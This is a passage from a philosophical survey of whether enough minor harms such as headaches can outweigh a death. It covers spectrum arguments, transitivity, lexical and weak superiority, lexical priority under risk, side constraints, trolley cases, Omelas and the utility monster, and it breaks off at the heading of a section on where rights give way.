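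Whatever is worse than something bad is itself bad, so every life after the fourth is bad too, including the last, whose pain is mild. But those who reject transitivity judge the first life to be worse than the last. Then the first life must also be bad, although Nebel stipulated that it isn't. To avoid this contradiction, they would have to say that something can be worse than a bad life without being bad, or that no life is good or bad. Temkin has suggested that words such as "hairy" work in the first of these ways. A head with a bald spot could have so much hair elsewhere that it is hairier than a hairy head, and yet be bald. Nebel answers that if the extra hair makes a head hairier, it should also count toward whether the head is hairy.

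Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer uses steps too small to feel. A man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body, with an off position and a thousand settings above it. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he receives $10,000 each time he moves up, so he always prefers to move up. At the top setting he has ten million dollars and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to the off position.

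Quinn concluded that the man's preferences are intransitive. Norcross denies that the man is just as comfortable after every step, so a utilitarian can't assume that each step makes him better off just because it makes him richer. Suppose the man compares each setting with zero and presses "yes", "no" or "indeterminate" to record whether the two feel the same. At some setting he will first fail to press "yes", and Norcross concludes that moving to that setting changes his comfort. Some of the money therefore comes with a loss of comfort. In any case, premises 1 to 3 don't depend on imperceptible differences, because anyone can tell a broken ankle from a sprained one.

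### Does the sequence reach headaches?

Carlson (2008) argues in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The assumption that a series of ever smaller harms will eventually reach a headache needs defending. The philosopher John Broome, who himself thinks that enough headaches can outweigh a life, found a gap of this kind in a similar argument that Dorsey had set out to resist. One of its premises was that for every harm there is a lesser one, enough of which would outweigh it. Broome pointed out that an infinite series of harms can satisfy this premise without ever falling below a certain level of badness.

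Suppose that the kth harm in a series has badness 50 + 50/k. The first harm, a death, has badness 100. The second has 75, the tenth has 55, and the hundredth has 50.5. Each harm is less bad than the one before it, but two cases of it are worse than one case of the earlier harm. Every harm in the series has a badness above 50, so the series never reaches a headache with a badness of 1. All the steps and transitivity could therefore be true without implying anything about headaches.

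Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, accepts that this is a formal flaw and repairs it with an explicit list. The list starts with the premature death of a young, innocent person. Further down are serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five. Later comes a barely noticeable headache one day a week, and the last item is a barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute and never returns. Schönherr judges that it is worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and worse still for a hundred people to have them five days a week. By transitivity, the hundred cases are worse than the one. Because the list is finite, enough steps of this kind must reach its last item.

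If each step needs ten times as many people as the last, a list with thirty steps needs 10³⁰ people at the bottom. This is far more than will ever live, but still finite.

Schönherr does not spell out the harms between a death and a daily migraine, where someone who thinks death is special would object. One can fill this gap by varying how much life a person loses, so that no step goes from dying to surviving. Losing forty years is slightly worse than losing thirty-nine, and so on down to losing a year, a day and finally a minute. It is hard to deny that enough headaches would be worse than one person dying a minute earlier in old age. Schönherr quotes a similar remark by the philosopher James Griffin, who doubted that extending a life, however briefly, is always better than letting the person see the northern lights.

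### Steps that are neither better nor worse

If the list is finite, anyone who keeps both Less and transitivity has to reject at least one step. They could do this by saying that the greater harm is worse than any number of the slightly lesser one, but they could also say that the two outcomes are incommensurable (neither better nor equally good), or that it is indeterminate which is better. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that either of the last two answers formally blocks such arguments, but say that each has a significant drawback, because the incommensurability or indeterminacy has to be "radical".

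To see why, suppose that for any number of people with one harm on the list, some number of people with the next harm would be worse. Then, step by step down the list, we reach the conclusion that enough headaches are worse than one death. A defender of Less must therefore say that this fails somewhere on the list. Suppose it fails between migraines six days a week and migraines five days a week. Then for some number of people with migraines six days a week, perhaps ten, no number of people with migraines five days a week would be worse, not even a trillion.

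The migraine case is more extreme than ordinary examples of incommensurability. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, but a large enough salary in one of them would usually make it the better choice. In the migraine case, no increase in the number of sufferers makes it possible to rank the two harms, even though they differ by only one day a week.

Nebel has a separate objection to this response. Suppose a sequence of lives begins with a bad life and ends with a good one, and each life is either worse than the one before or "on a par" with it, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Nebel assumes that a bad life is worse than any comparable life that isn't bad. The first life in the sequence that isn't bad would then have to be better than the one before it, which the setup rules out. So every life in the sequence must be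 bad, which contradicts the supposition that the last one is good. A defender of parity could reject Nebel's assumption, since if a life can be on a par with a neutral one, it might also be on a par with a slightly bad one.

Nebel is more hopeful about vagueness. Someone with one dollar isn't rich, and one more dollar never seems to make a person rich, but it would be absurd to conclude that a billionaire isn't rich. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and everybody rejects it even though nobody can name the dollar that makes the difference. The same problem can arise with words that depend on several things at once, such as "healthy". If someone is barely healthy in every respect, a slight rise in blood sugar should not make them unhealthy when their blood pressure greatly improves. But after enough of these trades, their blood sugar will be so high that they are ill. Thomas (2021),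 in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some sequences like Temkin's arise from vagueness, even though they differ in form from sorites arguments.

Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, tries to explain why each step seems right. He compares one person's death with a hundred cases of "near-death", in which a person becomes blind and deaf, loses all their limbs and loses much of their mental capacity. Because near-death is nearly as bad as death, we treat the two as equally bad and conclude that a hundred near-deaths are worse than one death. Li thinks it is reasonable to do this once but not repeatedly, because approximation is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) make a related proposal about a sequence of populations that Parfit discussed. They argue that some of these populations are only "almost better" than the ones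 before them, and that this relation, unlike "better", is not transitive.

These accounts show how people could be wrong about one of the steps, but not that they are. A person can use an approximation to reach a comparison that is strictly true. A shopper who rounds every price to the nearest dollar may still be right about which of two baskets costs more, and if all such comparisons are right, the baskets can be ranked without error building up. Li needs some step to be false, or only almost true, and showing that a step rests on an approximation doesn't establish that.

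Vagueness would explain why nobody can find which step fails, but rejecting a step would still be about as hard to defend. The exact dollar at which someone becomes rich matters little, because people just above and just below that amount are nearly equally well off. The dividing line on the list of harms matters far more, because wherever one draws it, no number of people suffering the harm just below it can outweigh some small number suffering the harm just above it.

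### Two kinds of tyranny

It would be easier to accept a break if a reasonable general rule for ranking outcomes produced one. Such a rule should stop tiny gains to many well-off people from outweighing a great loss to someone badly off. It should also not go to the other extreme and let a tiny gain to one person outweigh great losses to everyone else. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that no rule can do both while meeting some modest further conditions. Sakamoto lists the conditions, which no transitive ranking can meet together:

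- Minimal non-aggregation: a large enough gain to the worst-off person, if very badly off, outweighs small enough losses to any number of very well-off people.
- Minimal aggregation: large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is better.
- Pigou–Dalton transfer: moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the giver worse off than the receiver, does not make the outcome worse.
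- Replication invariance: if one outcome is at least as good as another, this remains true when the same number of copies of each person replaces that person in both outcomes.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, prove a version that does without weak Pareto and Pigou–Dalton, although its non-aggregation condition also covers small gains to the worst off. It replaces transitivity with a weaker condition, that a series of improvements never ends in an outcome worse than the one it began with. They illustrate the proof with 500 people, 100 of them at a welfare level of 0 and 400 at a level of 200. Suppose that raising one badly-off person by 3 units is worth a loss of 1 unit to each well-off person, however many there are. Make this trade once for each of the 100 people at the bottom:

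| | The 100 badly-off people | The 400 well-off people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all at 0 | all at 200 |
| After 1 trade | one at 3, the rest at 0 | all at 199 |
| After 100 trades | all at 3 | all at 100 |

Every trade is an improvement, so the final outcome cannot be worse than the starting one. In a version of the same two outcomes with only five people, one outcome has a single person at 3 and four people at 100, and the other has the single person at 0 and the four at 200. If gains of 100 to each of four people outweigh a loss of 3 to one, the outcome with the person at 0 is better. By replication invariance, the same is true with a hundred times as many people, so the starting outcome is better than the final one, which contradicts the first conclusion. The proof works for any gains and losses that satisfy the conditions.

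Each well-off person loses only 1 unit per trade but is in all 100 trades, while each person at the bottom is in only one. Anyone who judges the trades separately will approve all of them, and will end up taking 100 units from each of the 400 well-off people to give 3 units to each of the 100 people at the bottom.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism avoid the contradiction by violating non-aggregation. Leximin violates minimal aggregation instead. It puts the worst-off person first and considers the next worst off only to break ties. Asking which options are permissible, rather than which are better, doesn't help, because Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a matching result for any theory on which at least one option is always permissible.

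One can also reject replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule, the geometric Gini, that counts the best-off person's welfare once, the next person's twice, the next person's four times, and so on. The worst-off person's welfare then has more weight than everyone else's put together. With two people, the rule ranks levels of 3 and 10 above two levels of 5, by 16 to 15. Duplicating everyone reverses the ranking, with four people at 5 now above two at 3 and two at 10, by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues doubt that rejecting replication invariance is a promising response, though they allow that a given degree of inequality might be more alarming in a large population because it leaves more people badly off.

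Sakamoto shows that dropping replication invariance only partly solves the problem. Suppose that large gains to some fixed number of people, such as a hundred, always outweigh one person's small loss, whatever the size of the population. Even without replication invariance, no transitive ranking can combine this condition with non-aggregation and weak Pareto. A transitive ranking can combine the three if the first condition instead requires gains to a fixed share of the population. Sakamoto's example adds up how far people fall below a poverty line, and then gives some weight to the population's average welfare. Under this rule, large gains to a hundred people might outweigh one poor person's small loss in a town of a thousand, but not in a country of a hundred million, even if nobody else is affected.

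## Could a life be worth more than any amount of pleasure?

Rules such as Sakamoto's rank outcomes but don't explain why a death is so bad. Some philosophers have tried to explain this with a theory of well-being in which a good life contains something that no number of small pleasures can match.

The English utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test was to ask people who know two pleasures well. If they would not give up one for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of", it is of higher quality, and quantity hardly matters by comparison. For example, someone might refuse to give up poetry for any amount of good food. Dying takes away all of a person's higher pleasures, so Mill's view might seem to explain why no number of cured headaches could make up for a death.

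But Mill's judges choose between pleasures for themselves, and one person can enjoy only a limited amount of food. Ten billion people can enjoy far more between them. Mill's test therefore doesn't settle whether one stranger's enjoyment of poetry matters more than a small treat for each of them.

Mill saw no conflict between his view of higher pleasures and maximising happiness. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) explain in *Value Superiority* how he could have been right. Suppose higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, and some amount of poetry contains more pleasure than any amount of food. A utilitarian could then always aim for the most pleasure and still refuse to trade that much poetry for any amount of food.

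James Griffin called this sort of break a discontinuity. He thought that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with close relationships, accomplishment and great beauty, could be better than any number of years in which simple pleasure only slightly outweighs pain. Each dull year is worth as much as the first, but Griffin thought that such years "cannot add up to some other value". Parfit similarly claimed that a century of ecstasy would be better than an endless life whose only good things are Muzak and potatoes. Like Mill's test, both examples concern how one person's life should go.

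### Projects and headaches

Dorsey applies the idea to many people, arguing that a death is worse than any number of mild headaches because it destroys a person's long-term projects, while the headaches leave everyone's projects intact. *First steps in an axiology of goals* (Dorsey, 2011) sets three conditions for a "global project". It must unify a person's life, so that the story of that life couldn't be told without it. The person's own actions and decisions must help bring it about. And it must cover the whole life or a long part of it. Being a philosopher can be a global project, and so can climbing Mount Everest. Being a kidnap victim doesn't qualify, because the victim didn't bring it about, and neither does going to church every Christmas, because it does too little to unify a life. Dorsey calls lesser goods, such as a lollipop or a drink of water, "satisfactions".

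This account has the advantage of not treating every loss of life as worse than any number of headaches, since someone who dies a minute early in old age usually loses no project. But it gives some people less protection than others. Dorsey describes a woman, Janet, who drifts between short jobs, briefly attends school and has no global project, though her life may contain many satisfactions. Enough headaches could apparently outweigh her death, unless the projects she might have taken up later also count.

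Schönherr objects with an example. Bob's life project is to play the trombone, but the noise gives him such bad headaches that he has to take up the flute, his second choice. A million other people could have serious migraines for a month without losing any project. Dorsey's account implies that Bob's disappointment is worse than all the migraines, which is hard to believe. Dorsey could reply that only losing every possible project has this special importance. But then it would be worse for Bob alone to lose all his projects than for everyone else in the world to lose all but one of theirs. Schönherr adds that vagueness about what counts as a project doesn't help Dorsey, because Bob has clearly lost one and the people with migraines clearly have not.

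### Strong and weak superiority

Schönherr's objection applies wherever Dorsey draws the line. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general result about such lines, using two definitions:

- A is strongly superior to B if any amount of A is better than any amount of B.
- A is weakly superior to B if some amount of A is better than any amount of B.

Strong superiority is another name for lexical priority. If saving lives is only weakly superior to curing headaches, saving a hundred lives might outweigh curing any number of headaches, but curing enough headaches could still outweigh saving one life. Most goods are not related in either way. For example, someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will usually choose Copenhagen if the stay there is long enough.

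Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider a finite sequence of goods and assume that the ranking of all amounts of them is transitive and complete. They prove that if the first good is weakly superior to the last, some good in the sequence must be weakly superior to the next one. The reasoning is the same as for the list of harms. If enough of each good could match any amount of the one before, enough of the last could match any amount of the first.

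Parfit once proposed that the best things in life are worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good, though he admitted that this view sometimes struck him as "crazy". It has awkward results when two goods are almost equally good. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, replies that if Mozart's music only just counts among the best things and Haydn's only just misses, the view implies that a little Mozart would be better than any amount of Haydn.

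Defenders of superiority can reply that the break doesn't have to be so sharp. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* makes this reply, using another of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's results. They illustrate it with three goods that are worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further unit of a good adds half as much as the last:

| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit |
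|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best good | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middle good | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Least good | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of the best good is better than any amount of the least good, whose total value never reaches 4. Yet three units of the middle good are better than one of the best, and three units of the least good are better than one of the middle. So the best good is strongly superior to the least good, but no good is strongly superior to the next one down. Weak superiority still occurs between neighbours, since two units of the middle good are better than any amount of the least.

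In the sequence from death to headaches, this means nobody has to say that one person having migraines six days a week is worse than any number of people having them five days a week. They only have to say that some larger number of people having them six days a week is worse than any number having them five days a week, which is easier to accept. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that we could either give up superiority or accept that it doesn't always mark a radical difference in value. They find a break between pleasures of nearly the same intensity hard to believe, but less so if welfare also includes things such as achievement.

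Accepting weak superiority without strong superiority requires giving up independence, the principle that replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that under this principle weak superiority always implies strong superiority.

Suppose that saving ten lives is better than curing any number of headaches, but that curing a billion headaches is at least as good as saving one life. By independence, if we replace one of the ten lives saved with a billion cures, the result is at least as good. After ten replacements, ten billion cures are at least as good as saving ten lives, which contradicts the first assumption. So if saving ten lives is better than any number of cures, saving one life must be too.

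Independence can easily fail within one life, since a fifth dessert adds less to an evening than the first. It is harder to reject when the goods go to strangers who never meet, because what happens to one doesn't affect how well the others' lives go.

### A limit on small pleasures

Someone who does reject independence can put a limit on the total value of small pleasures. If the first person's pleasure is worth 1 and each additional person's pleasure adds half as much as the last, as in the table, the total is about 1.998 for ten people and never reaches 2, so no number of these pleasures can outweigh a life worth 2 or more.

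Halving is much too steep to be realistic, because a life worth only twice as much as one small pleasure would then outweigh any number of them. But suppose that relieving each headache adds 99.9999% as much value as relieving the one before. The total value then approaches, but never reaches, a million times the value of relieving the first headache, so a life worth that much would still outweigh relieving any number of headaches.

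The trouble is that the value of relieving one more headache depends on how many strangers have already had relief. After a million people, relieving the next headache is worth about 37% as much as relieving the first, and after ten million, about 1/22,000 as much. Suppose it would be worth walking for an hour to bring Carol a painkiller if nobody else had received one. If ten million strangers have, it is worth walking for only about a sixth of a second, even though her head hurts just as much.

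One could instead hold that the total badness of headaches has an upper limit, however many people suffer them. But then relieving Carol's headache would do almost no good while ten million other people have headaches, and would matter fully only if she were the only one still suffering. Someone who takes this view must also decide whether past headaches count. If they do, people may have already suffered so many that another one hardly matters.

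Smith (2025) objects in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that such a limit places different values on different people's well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a way to avoid this, though they are discussing pleasures within one life. Each pleasure can contribute an equal share of the total even if each additional one raises the total by less. If we apply this to ten people whose pleasures have a total value of 1.998, each person's pleasure is worth about 0.2. Everyone then counts equally, but each person counts for less as the group grows, so the value of Carol's relief still depends on how many strangers are in the group.

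### Pleasures that add nothing to a life

Bramble thinks Dorsey's view raises the same puzzle again. If every headache makes a person's life slightly worse, why couldn't enough headaches do more harm than the loss of a project? He answers that an extra mild headache doesn't make a life worse at all. He defends "whole-life welfarism", the view that something is good or bad only if it makes somebody's life as a whole better or worse in some way. A headache makes a person worse off while it lasts, but Bramble thinks most people would not care which of two lives had been theirs if the only difference was one extra mild headache.

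He argues that even hedonists can accept this. A small Jackson Pollock full of bright colors is more colorful than a huge Rothko in one or two drab ones, and making the Rothko bigger wouldn't make it more colorful. Similarly, he suggests, repeating exactly the same pleasure may add nothing to how pleasurable a life is. On this view, how pleasurable a life is depends on how many kinds of pleasure it contains and how pleasurable each is the first time.

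This doesn't carry over easily from one life to many. A child's first lollipop is a new kind of pleasure for that child, even if a billion other children have already had one. Bramble's view implies that it can make the child's life slightly better, and his view doesn't rule out a billion such improvements adding up to more than a death. To rule that out, he would have to treat humanity as a single painting in which one child's pleasure makes another's redundant, which is a strange way to think about separate people.

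Headaches raise a similar problem, even for people who have had them before. Bramble allows that many mild headaches in one life can make it worse. But if none of a thousand headaches makes any difference when added to those before it, it is unclear how together they make a life worse. If some of them do make a difference, a large enough crowd will include many people whose next headache is one that does. Bramble could say that it is vague when the harm begins, but he would then need to explain why vague harms don't add up across people.

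The hedonist version also has the odd implication that a person could lose nothing by dying. If the next ten years would bring a seventy-year-old only kinds of pleasure she has already enjoyed, those years would add nothing to her life. Other theories of welfare avoid this result, for example by counting her unfinished projects.

### The argument from probability

In the choices so far, the results were certain. Suppose instead that a friend has a headache, and the short drive to the pharmacy carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If avoiding a death has lexical priority over relieving pain, and this extends to every chance of a death, one must let the friend suffer. A hospital would also have to spend its whole budget on cutting one patient's risk of death by one in a trillion rather than spend any of it on painkillers.

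Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such theories risk becoming absurdly demanding, irrelevant to real decisions, or paradoxical. If the priority applied only to deaths that were certain to happen, it would hardly ever matter, because almost nothing is certain. Limiting the value of small pleasures avoids this objection because a death can then be only finitely bad, so a small enough risk of death can be worth taking to relieve a headache.

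Smith's paper is the most detailed recent reply to critics of lexical priority. He argues only that these critics rely on assumptions that defenders of the view can reject, not that lives have lexical priority. One assumption is that a death must be infinitely bad, which does lead to absurd results. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and three drugs would cure the disease but carry risks of a fatal reaction of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is an infinite expected loss, so all three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them.

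Smith avoids this by giving each outcome two numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The outcome with the higher first number is better, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. The three drugs now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor must choose the safest.

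The drive to the pharmacy is still a problem, because if it has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, it scores (−0.00000001, 0), which is worse than leaving the friend with a headache. One could ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in 50 million. The drive would then score (0, 0), and one could go. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore small chances don't distinguish a small risk of something bad from an equal risk of something much worse. If both chances were below the threshold, they wouldn't care whether a journey might kill one person or a thousand.

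Smith uses a pile of pills to raise another problem. In a version with slightly different numbers from his, the pile contains 100 million pills. Ten are poisoned, and the rest would cure the friend's headache. The chance that a random pill is poisoned is one in ten million, which is above the threshold, but the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in 100 million, which is below it. Someone who treats these as ten separate outcomes could therefore ignore them all. If each harmless pill is also treated as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, and there is no basis for a decision.

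Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal instead of those that are improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining. If a sober driver in a working car kills someone on a short drive, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. If someone picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no such explanation is needed. Dividing the outcomes more finely does not make any of them abnormal, because picking one particular pill needs no more explanation than picking any other. On this view, one may drive to the pharmacy despite the small risk of killing someone, but may not hand over a pill that might be poisoned.

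This lets a defender of lexical priority lead a fairly normal life, but it can forbid an act that is less likely to kill someone than an act it allows. Smith's rule forbids the pill even if only one pill in a trillion is poisoned, although the drive is then ten thousand times as likely to kill someone. He thinks the two choices really are different, but a person who cared only about preventing deaths would choose the pill.

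Smith also acknowledges the opposite problem but leaves it for later work. An outcome can be both probable and abnormal, so his rule could permit someone to ignore a likely death. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and stresses that people may ignore such risks but don't have to. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raised three objections to his approach to small risks, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

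## Do rights forbid killing for the greater total?

Dorsey and Bramble try to show that curing headaches can never make up for a death. Someone they fail to persuade can still think it wrong to kill a person to cure headaches, because it can be wrong to bring about the better of two outcomes. Suppose a healthy man dies in an accident and his organs save five patients. Most people would call this a better outcome than one in which he lives and the five die. But if a surgeon kills a healthy patient for the organs, people universally condemn it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*.

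### Side constraints

Nozick explained such judgements by treating people's rights as side constraints. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", on which people should minimise the total amount of rights violation. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a man he knows to be innocent. On a utilitarianism of rights, he should punish the man, because this violates one person's rights and stops the mob from violating many people's. A side constraint forbids the punishment, because he must not violate anyone's rights himself, whatever the mob does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that one can accept that three killings are in some sense worse than one and still deny that anyone may kill one person to stop someone else from killing three. Similarly, one can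 accept every step of the sequence from death to headaches and still refuse to kill.

Nozick based side constraints mainly on the separateness of persons. He also thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and Essential Scholars (2022) holds that the constraints protect this capacity. But Nozick asked why a utilitarian shouldn't then maximize meaning instead of happiness. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) defends such constraints by arguing that a person need not sacrifice himself for the best overall outcome, and that others may not override this freedom to bring that outcome about. So a man need not volunteer to die to cure strangers' headaches, and if he declines, nobody may kill him for the cure.

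The second step needs more support. People may be free not to give to a hospital, but many think the state may tax them to pay for it. Killing a man is far worse than taxing him, but then the size of his loss explains why killing him is wrong at least as much as his freedom to refuse does. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes the related criticism that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". A strong reason not to sacrifice one person for others might still give way when enough is at stake.

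Nozick allowed people to cross some of another person's moral boundaries without consent if they fully compensate that person. Nobody can compensate a man for killing him, so this exception does not cover killing. It might cover giving one man a headache to cure millions of others, if they pay him enough to leave him no worse off.

### Killing, letting die and using people

The philosophers Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm tried to work out more exactly which harms morality forbids. Foot distinguished between doing harm, such as holding a baby's head under water, and allowing it, such as walking past a baby who is face down in a puddle. She thought the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. This explains why a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it, and let a sixth who needs all of it die, but may not kill someone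 to save the five with a serum made from his body.

Another distinction is between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander turns it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley, but not that he may push a fat man in front of it to stop it, although this would also kill one person and save five. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with the Means Principle, which gives people a right not to be used without their consent. Pushing the man uses him because his body stops the trolley, while turning the trolley would save the five even if the siding were empty.

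Thomson complicated this explanation by adding a loop of track that leads from the siding back to the five. Turning the trolley now saves them only because the one worker's body stops it, so the Means Principle forbids turning it. Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could matter so much. Kamm looked at how the harm is connected to the good. Moving the trolley away from the five already frees them from it, and the same movement kills the one. Killing a patient for his organs doesn't save anyone until a surgeon transplants them.

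All these distinctions rule out making a headache cure from someone's body. But suppose a cloud of gas is drifting toward a city, where it will give mild headaches to millions. An engineer can divert it into a valley, where a lone hiker will breathe it and die. She would not be using the hiker, since the city would be just as safe if he had stayed at home. On the Means Principle, an act that uses nobody is permissible if its good results outweigh its bad ones. Someone who accepts this principle and thinks that enough headaches are worse than a death must accept that she may divert the gas if the city is large enough. Most people who object to killing for headaches would probably object to this too. If so, they object partly to the idea that headaches could outweigh a life, not only to how the person dies.

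The choice of whom to help raises the same problem. Norcross describes Fred, who has the only cure for an outbreak of minor headaches in a nearby town. On his way to the train, he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he saves the baby, he will miss the train, and everyone in the town will have a headache for an hour. Fred would not be killing or using the baby if he walked on. Nor would he violate any of the natural rights Nozick defended, which forbid harming others but never require helping them. Yet Norcross thinks that abandoning the baby to cure headaches is about as hard to accept as killing someone to cure them. Anyone who agrees needs some further reason why Fred must save the baby, such as the one contractualists offer.

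Norcross also argues that if Fred may walk on so that enough headaches are cured, it will be hard to maintain that nobody may ever kill to cure them. Suppose that curing ten million headaches justifies letting one person die, and that killing is a hundred times as bad as letting die. Then curing a billion headaches justifies a killing. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that a killing is worse than letting any number of people die. Norcross's counterexample is a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anyone inside Disneyland at noon. With ten seconds left, Jane can prevent this only by shooting Dick, a hard-of-hearing man who is still in the park.

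Saying that Jane must not shoot would be absurd. But Dick will die within seconds anyway, so she takes very little from him, and a defender of rights could make an exception for such cases. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, course notes on Norcross, suggests another reply. Killing might be only proportionally worse than letting die, but by so large a factor that nobody can imagine how many headaches would justify it. Killing to prevent headaches would then be wrong in every case that people can judge by intuition. But this reply still concedes life for headaches, since some number of headaches would be enough to justify killing.

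### Happiness that depends on a victim

Some of the best-known cases against adding up happiness come from literature. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to make all of humanity happy if he first had to torture one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on the condition that one lost soul, far away, lives in lonely torture. He thought it would be hideous to enjoy such happiness after knowingly accepting the bargain.

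Ursula K. Le Guin developed James's idea in her story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973). Omelas is a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a child, whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy room. Nearly all of them learn about the child when they are young, and most come to accept the arrangement. A few leave the city and never return.

The benefits in all these cases are large. The people of Omelas gain happy lives, so anyone who condemns the city must object to more than the adding up of trivial benefits. The cases differ in who does the harm. Alyosha would have to torture the child himself, and the citizens of Omelas keep theirs locked up, but James doesn't say that anyone torments the lost soul. For a utilitarian, the people who leave Omelas only lower the total, since they give up their own happiness and the child suffers as before. Leaving makes more sense if they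 care about whether they themselves take part in a wrong.

The Roman arena raises a separate worry, because the crowd enjoys the killing itself. Bentham thought that even a malicious pleasure is good in itself, though its effects are usually bad. Harsanyi disagreed, and in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that morality is based on goodwill toward others, and that goodwill toward one person can never require us to help him hurt another for fun.

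The objection to malicious pleasure is separate from the objection to adding up pleasures. If the spectators believe the deaths are faked, they enjoy the show as innocently as people enjoy a play, so Harsanyi would have to count their pleasure, but the victims still die. Anyone who would still object, however large the audience, must object to letting the spectators' pleasures add up to more than a death. Harsanyi's exclusion therefore deals with the usual version of the arena but doesn't apply to life for headaches, because wanting to be rid of a headache isn't malicious.

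### The utility monster

Nozick's best-known case against utilitarianism is the "utility monster", a being who gains far more from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to such a monster, even though only the monster would gain. The example appears in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

The problem of the utility monster doesn't depend on adding up small benefits, and refusing to add can make it worse. Suppose the monster would gain 1,001 units of welfare if ten people each lost 100. The total loss is 1,000, so a utilitarian favors the monster. If twenty people would each lose 100, the total loss is 2,000, and a utilitarian favors them. But someone who always helps whoever has the most at stake, measured only by the size of each person's gain or loss, favors the monster however many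 people would suffer.

Giving extra weight to the worse off helps if the monster already has a wonderful life. *Negative Utility Monsters* instead describes a monster that starts out in massive suffering, and suggests that people's intuitions may then reverse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit questioned whether anyone can really imagine a life with more welfare than billions of other lives combined. Billions of people with headaches are also hard to imagine, but each of them is an ordinary person with an ordinary pain.

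### One killing to prevent five

Side constraints face their own well-known difficulty, the paradox of deontology. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes someone who can prevent two people from violating the rights of two others only by violating a third person's rights in the same way. Most people think she must not do it. But if such violations are so bad, why not prefer one to two, or to five? Rawling, in *Deontology*, gives the consequentialist's answer that because intentional killings are bad, people should minimize them, even by committing one.

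The usual reply is that each person has a duty not to kill, but no duty to minimize killings. This removes any contradiction, but critics find it self-absorbed. An agent who lets five people die rather than kill one seems to care more about her own innocence than about the victims. Nozick and Kamm therefore emphasize the status of the person she refuses to kill. If it were permissible to kill him to prevent five killings, it would be permissible to kill anyone, including each of the five, for the same reason. Critics answer that people might also have a status that makes them worth saving even by killing someone, and that forbidding the killing denies this status to the five.

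If killing one person would lead to the better outcome, a stranger who hears about the choice seems to have reason to hope that the killer goes ahead. Yet few people would hope that a surgeon kills a patient for his organs, or that someone kills a man to cure headaches. A deontologist could reply that a murder makes an outcome much worse than an accidental death does. But then five murders should be much worse than one, and a stranger should still hope for the one murder that prevents the five. Anyone who finds this unacceptable may have to give up the idea that the killing is wrong even though its outcome is better.

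Someone persuaded by the paradox that a right may be violated to prevent more violations can still reject killing a person to cure headaches. Under a utilitarianism of rights, which seeks to minimize rights violations, it might be right to kill one person to prevent five murders. But killing one to cure headaches would add a violation and prevent none, since having a headache violates nobody's rights. Taken alone, however, this theory would also forbid stealing a vaccine to save a million people from a natural disease. To allow the theft, one must count some harms that violate nobody's rights, and then explain why headaches are not among the harms that count.

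### Where rights give way

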